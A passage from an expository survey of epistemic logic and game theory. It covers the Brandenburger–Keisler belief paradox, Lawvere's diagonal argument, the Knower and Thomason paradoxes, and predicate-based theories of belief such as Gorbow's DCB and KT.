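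The standard reply is that any doubt about Bob's partition belongs in the description of the worlds. If Ann is unsure whether Bob has found out her choice, the modeller adds a world where he has, as with *w*₅. In a universal model each world specifies everything that everyone believes, so the players seem to have nothing left to be unsure about. Aumann argued along these lines for a model whose worlds are the largest consistent sets of sentences about what the players know. Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, found a gap in the argument. Many different partitions of those worlds agree with all the sentences, as many as there are sets of real numbers. Saying that the players commonly know one particular set of partitions is therefore a real assumption, though an informal one.

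Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, defend smaller models differently, by appealing to a game's context. The context, such as a history or a set of conventions, leads the players to rule out certain beliefs, and it is "transparent" to them which beliefs remain. On this view, a modeller who leaves out some types is making a claim about the context.

Such claims can change what a theory predicts. Dekel and Siniscalchi assume that the players are rational, meaning they maximise their expected payoffs, and that this is common belief. In a type space that contains all beliefs, the players can then choose exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative beats it whatever the other players do. A smaller type space may allow fewer choices. In one of their examples, each player has three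 strategies and two types, and common belief in rationality leaves each player the two strategies that survive the deletion. If the modeller removes one type of each player, the row player has only one strategy left, although the payoffs have not changed.

Fukuda (2020) examines how much of the model the players need to know. The assumption that they are commonly certain of the model can be stated as a condition within it. The assumption holds if and only if, whenever a player believes something, it is common belief that she does. This condition is very demanding. The four-world model fails it because at *w*₁ Ann knows that she plays *u*, but Bob does not know that she knows it. Fukuda then shows that the argument from common belief in rationality to the deletion of dominated strategies needs much less. If the players' beliefs are consistent and they draw the logical consequences of them,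 each player only has to be certain of her own strategy and of how her own beliefs depend on the state of the world, not of how anyone else's beliefs do.

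## The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem: beliefs that no model can contain

A universal type space can exist because it limits the events that players have beliefs about. One natural limit is to require beliefs only about what the players can express in some language, but this is not enough if they can express facts about each other's beliefs. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) proves that no model of two players contains every belief that they can express in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

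Their proof is built around one sentence:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

A player's assumption here is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. Suppose Bob believes that Ann will show heads, and believes nothing else about her except what follows from that. His assumption is "Ann will show heads". He also believes that she will show heads or tails, but this is not his assumption, because it doesn't imply that she will show heads.

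The sentence cannot be true, because it leads to a contradiction whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Suppose she does. According to the sentence, she thinks Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. She does believe that, so in her view he is right, and she does not believe that his assumption is wrong. Now suppose she does not believe it. Then in her view Bob is mistaken about her, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

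This argument resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and assumes that Ann is aware of her own beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal version does not require the word "wrong" or require Ann to have beliefs about herself.

### Two sets of states

A belief model has a set of states for Ann and another for Bob, and each player's state determines what he or she believes about the other. Two possibility relations represent these beliefs. *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*, *y*) means that Ann, in state *x*, considers it possible that Bob is in state *y*, and *P*<sub>b</sub>(*y*, *x*) means that Bob, in state *y*, considers it possible that Ann is in state *x*. In every state, a player considers at least one of the other's states possible, and each player has at least one state in which he or she rules out one of the other's states.

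Write *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) for the set of all Bob's states that Ann considers possible at *x*, and let *Y* be any set of Bob's states, such as those where he shows heads. Then

- Ann believes *Y* at *x* if *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) ⊆ *Y*;
- Ann assumes *Y* at *x* if *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) = *Y*.

In any one state, therefore, Ann may believe many things about Bob but assumes exactly one.

A model has a hole at a statement about one player if the statement is true in at least one state but the other player has no state in which he or she assumes it. A model is complete for a language if it has no holes at statements in that language.

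If the language could describe every set of states, Cantor's argument would guarantee a hole. But a language with a finite or countable vocabulary has only countably many statements, so an infinite model might have enough states for all of them. Brandenburger and Keisler show that such a model exists if the language cannot mention the players' beliefs. The modeller assigns each statement to a state in which the other player assumes it. This assignment determines the possibility relations, but it cannot change what any statement means, because no statement mentions those relations. If the language can mention beliefs, the assignment can change what some statements mean.

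### The diagonal formula

The formal counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" is the diagonal formula

*D*(*x*): for every *y*, if *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*, *y*) then not *P*<sub>b</sub>(*y*, *x*).

In every state that Ann considers possible for Bob, he rules out her actual state *x*. Ann therefore believes that Bob's assumption about her is wrong.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes *D*. Suppose she had such a state, *x*₀. Then in every state she considers possible for Bob at *x*₀, he would consider possible exactly the states where *D* holds. There are two cases.

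1. *D* holds at *x*₀. Take any state *y* that Ann considers possible for Bob. Because *D* holds at *x*₀, Bob rules out *x*₀ at *y*. But at *y* he considers possible all the states where *D* holds, and *x*₀ is one of them.
2. *D* fails at *x*₀. Then Ann considers possible some state *y* in which Bob considers *x*₀ possible. But at *y* he considers possible only states where *D* holds, so *D* holds at *x*₀.

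Both cases are contradictory. The proof would not work if Bob merely believed *D*, because belief guarantees the "only" in case 2 but not the "all" in case 1.

The four-world model also lacked a belief that Ann might reasonably have had, and the modeller could supply it by adding a fifth world, but adding a state does not work here. Suppose that Bob assumes *D* in some state *y*, and the modeller adds a new state for Ann in which she considers only *y* possible. The modeller must decide whether Bob, at *y*, considers the new state possible. If he does not, *D* holds at the new state, and his assumption leaves out a state where *D* holds. If he does, *D* fails at the new state, and his assumption includes a state where *D* fails. Either way, Bob no longer assumes *D* at *y*, so Ann's new belief is not the one the modeller wanted to add.

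### Where the holes are

This does not yet prove that every model has a hole, because completeness requires beliefs only about statements that are possible. If Bob never assumes *D*, it is no defect that Ann cannot believe he does. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore prove that every belief model has a hole at one or more of these statements:

- Statement 0: anything that is true in every state.
- Statement 1: Bob considers every state of Ann's possible.
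- Statement 2: Ann believes statement 1.
- Statement 3: Bob believes statement 2.
- Statement 4: Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong (*D*).
- Statement 5: Bob assumes statement 4.

Suppose a model has no hole at statements 0 to 3. Ann then has a state in which she believes statement 3, and *D* must hold there. Otherwise, she would consider possible some state in which Bob considers her actual state possible. It would follow from the nested beliefs that Bob rules out nothing in that state, and then that he rules out nothing in any state, which contradicts the definition of a belief model. So *D* is possible. If there is no hole at *D* either, Bob has a state in which he assumes it, which makes statement 5 possible. But Ann can never believe statement 5, so she cannot assume it either, and the model has a hole there.

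First-order logic can express all six statements, so no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. Statement 5 has to be on the list, because Brandenburger and Keisler construct a model with no hole at any of the others.

### What the theorem depends on

The impossibility disappears if players only have to be able to believe each possible statement, not assume it. In one model that meets this requirement, Ann's states are matched one to one with Bob's, and in each state she considers only the matching state possible. Bob's beliefs are defined the same way, with a matching of his own. If a statement about Bob is true in some state of his, Ann believes it in her matching state. The model meets the requirement in a rather trivial way, since each player is always certain of the other's exact state, but it shows that the paradox cannot arise in the usual logics of belief, which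 have no way to express "assumes".

A model can also be complete for one player. If Bob has three states, they form seven nonempty sets, and Ann can assume any of these if she has seven states. But Bob would then need 127 states to assume every nonempty set of Ann's states, and Ann would need even more to assume every set of his. Restricting the players to sets they can express removes this counting problem, but the diagonal formula still prevents a model from being complete for both players.

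The third way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to remove negation, as in Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language, which keeps "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". They use topology to build a complete model for it. Leaving the players' strategies aside, each state is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A set of sequences is closed if it contains every sequence that its members approximate ever more closely. For example, a closed set that contains 1000…, 0100…, 0010… and so on must also contain the sequence of all 0s. A theorem of topology supplies a continuous map from the sequences onto the nonempty closed sets, and in each state a player assumes the set that the map assigns to that state. For every nonempty closed set, there is therefore a state in which a player assumes it, and every statement in the positive language describes a closed set.

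This would fail with negation, because the sequences outside a closed set need not form a closed set. The players in this model cannot express *D*, though they can express its denial, which is that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her actual state possible.

### Reducing two players to one

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, trace the proof to a general diagonal argument that F. William Lawvere published in 1969. Let *X* be a set and *V* a set of values, such as true and false. Suppose each member *x* of *X* represents a function *g*<sub>x</sub> from *X* to *V*, and every such function has a member of *X* that represents it. Lawvere proved that every operation α on *V* then has a fixed point.

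Let *p* be the function *p*(*x*) = α(*g*<sub>x</sub>(*x*)). Some member *c* of *X* represents *p*, so *g*<sub>c</sub>(*c*) = *p*(*c*) = α(*g*<sub>c</sub>(*c*)), which makes *g*<sub>c</sub>(*c*) a fixed point of α. But negation has no fixed point when the values are true and false, so the members of *X* cannot represent every function from *X* to those values. Cantor's theorem follows, because each such function corresponds to a subset of *X*. Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, is the case where *g*<sub>x</sub>(*y*) means that *y* is a member of *x*.

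Lawvere's argument has one set and one relation, while a belief model has two of each. Abramsky and Zvesper combine the two possibility relations into a single relation on Ann's states:

*R*(*x*, *x*′): at *x*, Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers *x*′ possible.

If Ann believes at *x*₀ that Bob assumes *p*, then *R* leads from *x*₀ to exactly the states where *p* holds. "Ann believes that Bob assumes" therefore behaves like a single person's assumption, and *D*(*x*) means that *R* does not lead from *x* back to *x*.

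The same method yields a contradiction for longer chains, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes *p*", where *p* is about Ann. The modeller combines three relations instead of two. The original sentence needs only one "assumes" because the contradiction follows whenever the last player in the chain can assume every relevant statement and each earlier player can believe every relevant statement about the next.

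Abramsky and Zvesper's version gives a fixed point for any operation on statements that the language can express, so a contradiction arises only if one of these operations has no fixed point. Every operation in a positive language is monotone, meaning that weakening the statement it is applied to never strengthens the result. Monotone operations have fixed points for the same reason that the circular definition of common knowledge has a solution.

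### The strangest thing Bob believes

Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, argue that the paradox would remain even if people had no strongest belief, because any description that picks out one of Bob's beliefs can replace "Bob's assumption". For example, suppose Ann believes that Bob's strangest belief is that she believes his strangest belief is false. Does she believe that his strangest belief is false?

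Suppose Ann believes that Bob's strongest belief is that she believes his strongest belief is false. If she does believe his strongest belief is false, then she believes that she does not believe this. If she is correct about her own beliefs, she does not, which is a contradiction. Now suppose she does not believe his strongest belief is false. If she is aware of what she does not believe, she believes that she does not believe this. She therefore believes that Bob's strongest belief is false, which is again a contradiction.

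"Ann believes that the strangest thing Bob believes is false" has two readings. On the first, Ann believes that Bob's strangest belief is false without knowing what it is, perhaps because a trusted friend told her so. On the second, Ann rejects the specific claim that is Bob's strangest belief. For example, she might reject the claim that the universe has 63 spatial dimensions without knowing that Bob believes it. Holliday and Pacuit derive a contradiction on both readings. They find the same pattern of reasoning in the Knower paradox, which concerns sentences about whether someone knows or believes them.

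Their derivations use only Ann's beliefs, so they conclude that the paradox depends less on having two players than the earlier literature suggested. This is true of their version, but it requires Ann to be fully aware of her own beliefs and correct about them. Neither result includes the other, because Brandenburger and Keisler's proof doesn't require this condition but does require Bob's belief to be his strongest, in order to connect his beliefs to Ann's actual state.

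### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the oddity of asserting sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it." A Moore sentence, which has the form "*p*, and I do not believe *p*", may be true, but its speaker seems unable to believe it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, asks whether the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox is of this kind.

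Yamada calls a sentence unbelievable if a reasoner believes it in no state of any model that meets certain conditions on belief. Whether the Moore sentence is unbelievable depends on those conditions. If Ann believes it, she believes *p* and also believes that she does not believe *p*. This is inconsistent if she is aware of believing *p*, but otherwise it need not be. Yamada's example has two worlds. At each world Ann considers only the other possible, and *p* is true only at the second. At the first world she therefore believes *p*. She also believes there that she does not believe *p*, because at the second world she considers only the first possible, where *p* is false. So she believes the Moore sentence at the first world, and her beliefs are consistent.

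Ann cannot believe "Bob assumes *D*" if her beliefs are consistent, even if she lacks self-awareness. This is unusual. Yamada proves that in the ordinary logic of one reasoner's beliefs, if consistency is the only condition, every sentence that can be true can also be believed. The proof adds a new state in which the reasoner considers possible only a state where the sentence is true, but the same repair fails for *D*.

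Yamada concludes that the paradox is Moorean in a generalised sense, because "Bob assumes *D*" is true in exactly the same states as "Bob assumes *D*, and Ann does not believe it". But every sentence Ann cannot believe passes this test, since adding "and Ann does not believe it" does not change where the sentence is true. It is more informative to compare why she cannot believe each sentence. She cannot believe the Moore sentence because of what she knows about her own mind, while a diagonal argument shows that she cannot believe "Bob assumes *D*". Other sentences about several people are closer to Moore's. For example, if Ann is aware of her own beliefs, she cannot believe "Bob believes it is raining, but I think he may not", although Bob can believe the same thing about the two of them.

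### Infinite sequences and true contradictions

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which means that all later ones are untrue. The list is paradoxical, although no sentence in it seems to refer to itself. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, constructs a similar case for beliefs, first with two infinite sequences of players and then with Ann and Bob over time. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that at every later moment she will believe that his assumption at that moment is wrong.

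By the same reasoning as before, Ann believes at a given moment that Bob's assumption is wrong exactly when there is some later moment at which she does not believe it. If she believed it at every moment, there would be no such later moment, so she could not believe it at the first. If there is a moment when she does not believe it, she believes it at every later moment. But she can believe it at the next moment only if there is a moment after that when she does not, and there is none. So avoiding direct self-reference does not remove the difficulty.

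A more radical approach changes the logic. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (Başkent, 2015) gives some models that use paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, and others that use a set theory in which a set may contain itself. Başkent describes the paradox as solved in these models, but Karimi reads the same work as showing that it persists in both settings with different properties. A paraconsistent model can accommodate the troublesome sentence only by allowing some statements to be both true and false.

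### Giving players the analyst's language

Game theorists write their models in ordinary mathematics, which includes first-order logic. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that players should have the same tools, unless the analyst has some special position. If players do have these tools, the theorem seems to imply that they can think of statements they cannot assume.

The theorem shows that no state in a given model contains a certain assumption, but sometimes this is only because the modeller left the state out. If a model has a hole at *D*, for example, the modeller can add a state in which Bob considers possible exactly the states where *D* holds. As long as Ann's beliefs stay the same, *D* still holds in the same states, and Bob now assumes it. Statement 5 is different, because there is no model in which Ann believes that Bob assumes *D*.

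Yet it may be true that he does. Holliday and Pacuit imagine that Ann is a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, apart from what is true in every state, and that this is the strongest thing Bob believes about her. The story is consistent, and a third person, Carol, could believe it, because adding her beliefs to the model does not affect whether *D* holds in any of Ann's states. The limit therefore comes from Ann's place in the situation and does not apply to everyone who uses the language. Similarly, an onlooker could predict Binmore's machines, but their opponents could not. The analyst does have a special position, because nobody in the model has beliefs about the analyst.

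The positive language restores completeness by letting the players express less than the analyst can. They can express the thought that Bob's assumption may be right as far as Ann can tell, but not its negation. That is an odd restriction on people who are supposed to reason perfectly, although it may not matter for game theory. Two explanations of why rational players would solve a game by backward induction, working back from its last move, rely on complete models. Both avoid the theorem through topological restrictions like those of the positive language. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any logic can express rationality and belief in rationality, have a complete model for every game, and yield the standard solutions.

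## Belief as a predicate of sentences

Brandenburger and Keisler judged their models by what players could express in a language, but still represented beliefs as sets of states. Logicians can also write beliefs directly into the language, in either of two ways.

A modal operator, like "not", goes in front of a sentence to make a longer one. Treated as an operator, "Bob believes that" turns "Ann is tired" into "Bob believes that Ann is tired". A belief predicate applies to the name of a sentence, as "is tall" applies to the name "Bob". So *B*<sub>b</sub>(⌜*p*⌝) means that Bob believes the sentence whose code number is ⌜*p*⌝. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, describes the difference between operators and predicates as the difference between using a sentence and mentioning it.

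### What only a predicate can express

With a predicate, "everything Bob believes about Ann is true" becomes

for every *x*, if *B*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) and *x* is about Ann, then *x* is true.

Here *x* ranges over the code numbers of sentences, and "about Ann" might mean that the sentence contains Ann's name. An operator cannot attach to *x*, because a variable is not a sentence. With an operator, we can only state the instances separately, such as "if Bob believes that Ann is tired, then Ann is tired", and there are infinitely many.

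Reasoners often need general statements about beliefs when they think about each other. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments* gives the example of an agent who believes that it knows everything another agent knows. In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis (1988) wants a reasoner to be able to think that it has a false belief without knowing which one.

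The price is that the fixed-point lemma now covers properties such as "Ann knows it" and "Bob doesn't believe it".

### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 how much damage this does. Let *K* be a predicate for Ann's knowledge, and write *K*(φ) for *K*(⌜φ⌝) to keep the lines short. In the version that Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, sets out, Ann's knowledge has three properties, for all sentences φ and ψ:

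- Truth: *K*(φ) → φ.
- Known truth: *K*(*K*(φ) → φ), so Ann knows that her knowledge is true.
- Closure: if Peano arithmetic proves φ → ψ and Ann knows φ, she knows ψ.

The fixed-point lemma supplies a sentence κ that is true exactly when Ann knows its negation. A contradiction follows in six lines:

1. κ ↔ *K*(¬κ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. *K*(¬κ) → ¬κ, by truth.
3. ¬κ. If κ were true, line 1 would give *K*(¬κ), and line 2 would then give ¬κ.
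4. *K*(*K*(¬κ) → ¬κ), by known truth. Ann knows line 2.
5. *K*(¬κ), by closure. The step from line 2 to line 3 used only logic and line 1, which arithmetic proves, so Ann can take it too.
6. κ, from lines 1 and 5. This contradicts line 3.

*The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* explains that the argument needs Ann to know the conclusion of only one particular proof, which she could learn by reading the proof above. The objection to closure, that nobody knows every consequence of what they know, therefore does little to weaken the argument. Weakening known truth is more promising. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) restores consistency this way while keeping truth itself, so Ann's knowledge is always true, but she doesn't know this in full generality.

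Montague published a shorter version in 1963. It keeps the property that whatever Ann knows is true, and replaces the other two properties with the rule that if the system proves φ, it also proves that Ann knows φ. The proof uses a sentence λ that is true exactly when Ann does not know it. If she knew λ, it would be true, and she would not know it. She therefore does not know λ, so λ is true. This proves λ in the system, and by the rule the system also proves that Ann knows λ, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that she does not. Laan calls the result a strengthening of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define its own truth predicate. A truth predicate would have both of Montague's properties and more.

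### Beliefs that may be false

A theory of belief might seem safer, because it has no need of the truth property. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it can still fail. In Bolander's statement of the theorem, five conditions on Ann's beliefs are jointly inconsistent with formal arithmetic if they hold for all sentences:

- Self-trust: *B*(*B*(φ) → φ). Ann believes that φ is true if she believes it.
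- Inference: if she believes φ → ψ and believes φ, she believes ψ.
- Arithmetic: she believes every theorem of formal arithmetic.
- Introspection: *B*(φ) → *B*(*B*(φ)). If she believes φ, she believes that she does.
- Consistency: she never believes φ ∧ ¬φ.

The argument using κ also works with belief in place of knowledge. By self-trust, Ann believes that *B*(¬κ) implies ¬κ, so by the same inference as before, she believes ¬κ. By introspection she also believes *B*(¬κ), and by arithmetic she believes that *B*(¬κ) is equivalent to κ. She therefore believes κ as well, which violates consistency.

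No step assumes that any of Ann's beliefs is true. The contradiction arises because she thinks that they are.

Laan proves a variant that drops self-trust as an axiom. Instead, Ann must believe every theorem of the theory, including those about her own beliefs. One of these theorems is that she never believes both φ and ¬φ, so she believes that she is consistent. Together with inference and introspection, this belief leads to a contradiction.

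### A paradox for two

Reasoners cannot easily avoid these problems by thinking only about each other. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) explains that when two players predict each other's strategies, each indirectly reasons about their own mind, because the other player's reasoning is partly about them.

The following pair of sentences makes the problem precise:

- α: Bob knows β.
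- β: Ann does not know α.

Each sentence concerns one person's knowledge of the other sentence. The fixed-point lemma guarantees that the pair exists, because it supplies a β for which

β ↔ ¬*K*<sub>a</sub>(*K*<sub>b</sub>(β)).

Laan derives a contradiction from the assumptions that φ is true whenever Ann knows that Bob knows φ, and that both of them know every theorem. The proof uses a sentence β that is provably equivalent to "Ann does not know that Bob knows β". If Ann knew that Bob knows β, then β would be true, so she would not know that Bob knows β. She therefore does not know that Bob knows β, so β is true. This proves β, so Bob knows β. It is then also a theorem that Bob knows β, so Ann knows that he does, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that she does not.

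A second theorem of Laan's replaces knowledge with belief and assumes nothing about truth. It assumes that both people believe all theorems and whatever follows from their beliefs. Ann never believes both that Bob believes φ and that Bob believes ¬φ. Whenever she believes that Bob believes φ, she also believes that he believes she has that belief. These assumptions are inconsistent too, even though they allow Ann to be wrong about Bob.

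Logicians have often dealt with the liar paradox by typing, which means limiting a predicate's axioms to sentences that do not contain that predicate. Suppose the axioms for Ann's knowledge cover only sentences without the predicate "Ann knows", and the axioms for Bob's cover only sentences without "Bob knows". Each set of axioms is consistent by itself, but the two together are not. Bob's axioms apply to β, where "Bob knows" appears only inside quotation marks, and Ann's axioms apply to α, where the same is true of "Ann knows", so the earlier proof still works. To block it, the modeller has to either keep both predicates out of the sentences that either set of axioms covers or arrange the predicates in a joint hierarchy. Keeping both predicates out is simpler, but it leaves Ann with no axioms for her knowledge of what Bob knows.

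### Koons and the chain store

In the dissertation *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), Robert Koons constructs versions of the liar paradox in which "provable", "self-evident" or "justifiable" replaces "true". Koons argues that such sentences matter, however artificial they may look, because game theorists already accept the principles behind them whenever they rely on common knowledge or mutual belief.

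One of the puzzles Koons analyses is the chain-store paradox, due to the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town a competitor decides in turn whether to enter the market. A version with two towns is enough to show how a liar-like circle can arise. The payoffs in each town are:

| | Store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor stays out** | 5 | 1 |
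| **Competitor enters, store shares the market** | 2 | 2 |
| **Competitor enters, store starts a price war** | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, a rational store will share the market, because sharing earns it 2 and fighting earns it 0. The competitor there will therefore stay out only if he suspects that the store fights even when fighting doesn't pay. Once the competitor in the first town has entered, a price war there costs the store 2 but gains it 3 in the last town if it scares off the other competitor, so the price war is rational exactly when it deters him.

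Let *R* be the sentence "a price war in the first town is rational". If the last competitor is justified in believing *R*, he can infer from a price war only that the store is rational, so he enters and the war was irrational. Suppose that if he is not justified in believing *R*, he stays out because he takes the war as a sign that the store is irrational. Then *R* is true exactly when he is not justified in believing it.

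This is Montague's λ with "justified in believing" in place of "knows", derived from the payoffs instead of the fixed-point lemma. Montague's contradiction follows if ideal players' justified beliefs are always true and such players are justified in believing whatever they can prove from common knowledge. The weakest assumption is the one about how the competitor interprets a price war he cannot explain, since the circularity disappears if he dismisses it.

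Koons's own solution adapts an idea of the philosophers Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge. The context determines which level of a hierarchy each use of a word like "true" belongs to. Two players who both talk about what is "justifiable" may then mean different things and so not contradict each other.

### Limiting what the axioms cover

The most direct repair is to keep the axioms but apply them to fewer sentences. In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted the axioms to what Bolander calls regular sentences, in which the belief predicate applies only to a quoted formula that is itself regular, never to a bare variable. They proved that the knowledge axioms are consistent with arithmetic under this restriction, and so are Thomason's five conditions.

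"Ann believes that Bob has correct beliefs about when the train leaves" is regular, because the quoted formula is about the train and its only variable stands for a time. "The user believes that the system utters only what it believes" is not regular, because it is about all the sentences the system might utter. κ is not regular either, because the fixed-point lemma builds it by applying *K* to a sentence specified by a calculation instead of a direct quotation. The language still contains κ, but the axioms no longer imply anything about it.

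This gives up most of what made the predicate attractive. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered some of it in 1998 by allowing statements about all the sentences in a designated set. In Bolander's proof of their result, the designated set contains exactly the regular sentences. A reasoner can then apply the axioms to "every regular sentence that Bob believes about Ann is true". That sentence doesn't cover any of Bob's beliefs that are themselves generalisations about beliefs, such as his belief that Ann is wrong about something.

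### Drawing the references as a graph

Bolander looks for the feature that separates the safe sentences from the dangerous ones, and finds it in a graph. Each sentence is a point, with arrows to the sentences that its truth depends on:

- "φ and ψ" has arrows to φ and to ψ.
- "Some *x* has property *A*" has an arrow to each of its instances.
- "Ann believes φ" has an arrow to φ, if φ is one of the sentences that the axioms cover.
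- "Not φ" has an arrow to φ, which Bolander marks as negative.

The axioms are consistent for the sentences they cover if no path through the graph crosses negative arrows infinitely often. Bolander proves this by showing that "Ann believes φ" could then be equivalent to φ for each of those sentences, which would make all the knowledge and belief axioms true.

For example, λ leads by a negative arrow to "Ann knows λ", which leads back to λ. A path can go round this loop forever, crossing the negative arrow each time. The sentence β has a longer loop of the same kind, which runs through Ann's knowledge and then Bob's. But a sentence that is true exactly when Ann believes it has a loop with no negative arrow. It refers to itself but causes no contradiction, because it can consistently be either true or false.

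Regular sentences pass the test because every path from them ends. An arrow from "Ann believes φ" to φ removes a layer of quotation, and the other arrows lead to simpler sentences without adding a layer.

Bolander uses the graphs to admit more formulas than Morreau and Kraus do, adding those in which the belief predicate applies to a variable outside the scope of any negation. "Bob believes something" then needs no designated set. "Everything Bob believes is true" still needs one, because "everything" is short for "not something that is not". Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language avoids their paradox by excluding negation altogether, whereas Bolander excludes negation only where it can form part of an endless path.

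### Whether operators are any safer

Many logicians took Montague's theorem as a reason to return to modal operators. Perlis argues that this is a mistake, since operators seem safe only because the usual modal languages cannot express enough to construct κ. People assert the result of substituting one expression for another when they say things like "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood". When Perlis adds a device for doing this, modal logics of knowledge and belief are no safer than predicates.

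A defender of operators can reply that they are safe because they lack this device. Perlis answers that a reasoner without it could not understand a question about why it chose one word over another, and so would be a poor model of common sense. This argument is persuasive for reasoners that talk to each other, but less so for players who only choose heads or tails.

Perlis also suspects that part of the trouble comes from treating belief as timeless. Suppose a reasoner has exactly two beliefs and notices this. It now has a third belief, that it has only two, and this belief is false. If it had instead noticed that it has *at least* two beliefs, the new belief would have been true. Perlis therefore looks for theories whose general principles still hold when a reasoner adds a belief.

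Johannes Stern tried to keep the predicate but remove the self-reference, by giving the names of sentences too little structure for the fixed-point lemma to work. Most principles of modal logic then become consistent. Laan objects that the same paradoxes return once the theory also covers beliefs about particular things, such as Ann's belief about a certain coin that it is biased. Laan also argues that a predicate of sentences must allow quotation and substitution, because those are part of what sentences are, and compares a theory of sentences without them to arithmetic without multiplication.

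### Possible worlds for a predicate

Laan instead keeps self-reference and examines which possible-worlds models are compatible with it. In these models, a reasoner believes a sentence at a world if the sentence is true at every world that the reasoner's arrows lead to. This definition always works for a belief operator, because the modeller can evaluate the simpler sentences first. A belief predicate may apply to the name of a sentence that contains the same predicate, so there may be no order in which to evaluate the sentences.

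A two-world example shows how two reasoners can produce a contradiction that neither would produce alone. At world *w*, Ann considers only *v* possible, and at *v*, Bob considers only *w* possible. These are the only two arrows in the model. The belief version of β is true exactly when Ann does not believe that Bob believes it. At *w*, Ann believes that Bob believes β exactly when he believes it at *v*, and he believes it at *v* exactly when β is true at *w*. So β is true at *w* exactly when it is false there, and no such model exists. Removing either arrow would remove the contradiction.

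Laan's main theorem generalises a result of Volker Halbach and Graham Leigh from one predicate to several. A pattern of arrows allows a model, whatever the other facts are, if and only if the reasoners' combined arrows contain no endless path. This condition rules out loops, including the arrow from each world to itself that knowledge requires.

Laan's condition also rules out ordinary consistent belief. The usual models guarantee consistency by giving every world at least one arrow, so any path can continue forever. Under his condition, every path must end at a world where the reasoner considers nothing possible and therefore believes every sentence, including contradictions. Such models are mathematically consistent, but they are a strange way to represent a rational person.

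### A system that proves what its agents believe

Gorbow's system DCB, which stands for "deductively closed belief", has a single belief predicate that applies to every sentence of the language, including those that contain the predicate. There are no types and no excluded sentences. Besides arithmetic, DCB assumes that there is at least one agent and that agents draw the consequences of their beliefs. Its distinctive axiom is a reflection axiom:

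every agent believes every sentence that DCB proves.

The axiom refers to a system that includes the axiom itself. Gorbow constructs the axiom using the fixed-point lemma, which also produces the paradoxes here.

The same lemma makes common belief definable. For a group of agents, there is a formula *C* such that

*C*(φ) ↔ every agent in the group believes φ and believes *C*(φ).

This is the circular definition of common knowledge from the possible-worlds models, written as a formula about sentences. In those models, the modeller had to specify the largest solution. In DCB, Gorbow proves by a method based on Löb's theorem that any two formulas that provably satisfy the equivalence are provably equivalent to each other. Common belief is then closed under inference and includes everything DCB proves, although it appears in none of the axioms. A system with modal operators would need an addition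 to express common belief, such as a new operator with its own axioms.

DCB avoids Thomason's theorem by assuming much less about the agents. It does not require them to trust themselves or to have true or consistent beliefs. It permits a reasoner who believes exactly the theorems of DCB, and also one who believes every sentence. DCB therefore describes how beliefs spread through inference but explains little about what makes them reasonable.

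To describe knowledge, Gorbow extends DCB to a system called KT, which adds a truth predicate *T*. The truth property becomes a single axiom: for every sentence *s*, if an agent knows *s*, then *T*(*s*). If either φ or "φ is true" is provable in KT, so is the other, but KT does not assume that the two are equivalent. The Knower argument therefore stops at line 2, because in KT "Ann knows ¬κ" implies only "¬κ is true", not ¬κ itself. Gorbow considers this a more faithful statement of the idea that knowledge requires truth.

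Gorbow proves KT consistent by repeatedly revising a guess about which sentences are true at each world. The first guess can be anything. At each stage, an agent knows the sentences that the previous guess makes true at every world she considers possible. This determines which sentences are true at that stage, which gives the next guess. Every finite collection of KT's axioms holds from some stage onwards, and a proof can use only finitely many axioms, so no proof reaches a contradiction. Laan's condition does not apply, because knowledge at each stage depends on truth at the stage before. In a model with one world, λ switches between true and false at every revision.

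However, the process never settles, and no single stage has to satisfy all the axioms. KT contains an older theory of truth that has no model in which the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding the natural axiom that whoever knows φ knows that they know it makes KT inconsistent, so that principle needs a different formulation. The reflection axiom also can't cover KT itself. If agents knew everything KT proves, and whatever they knew was true, KT would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

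## Löb's theorem and trust in a reasoner with the same axioms

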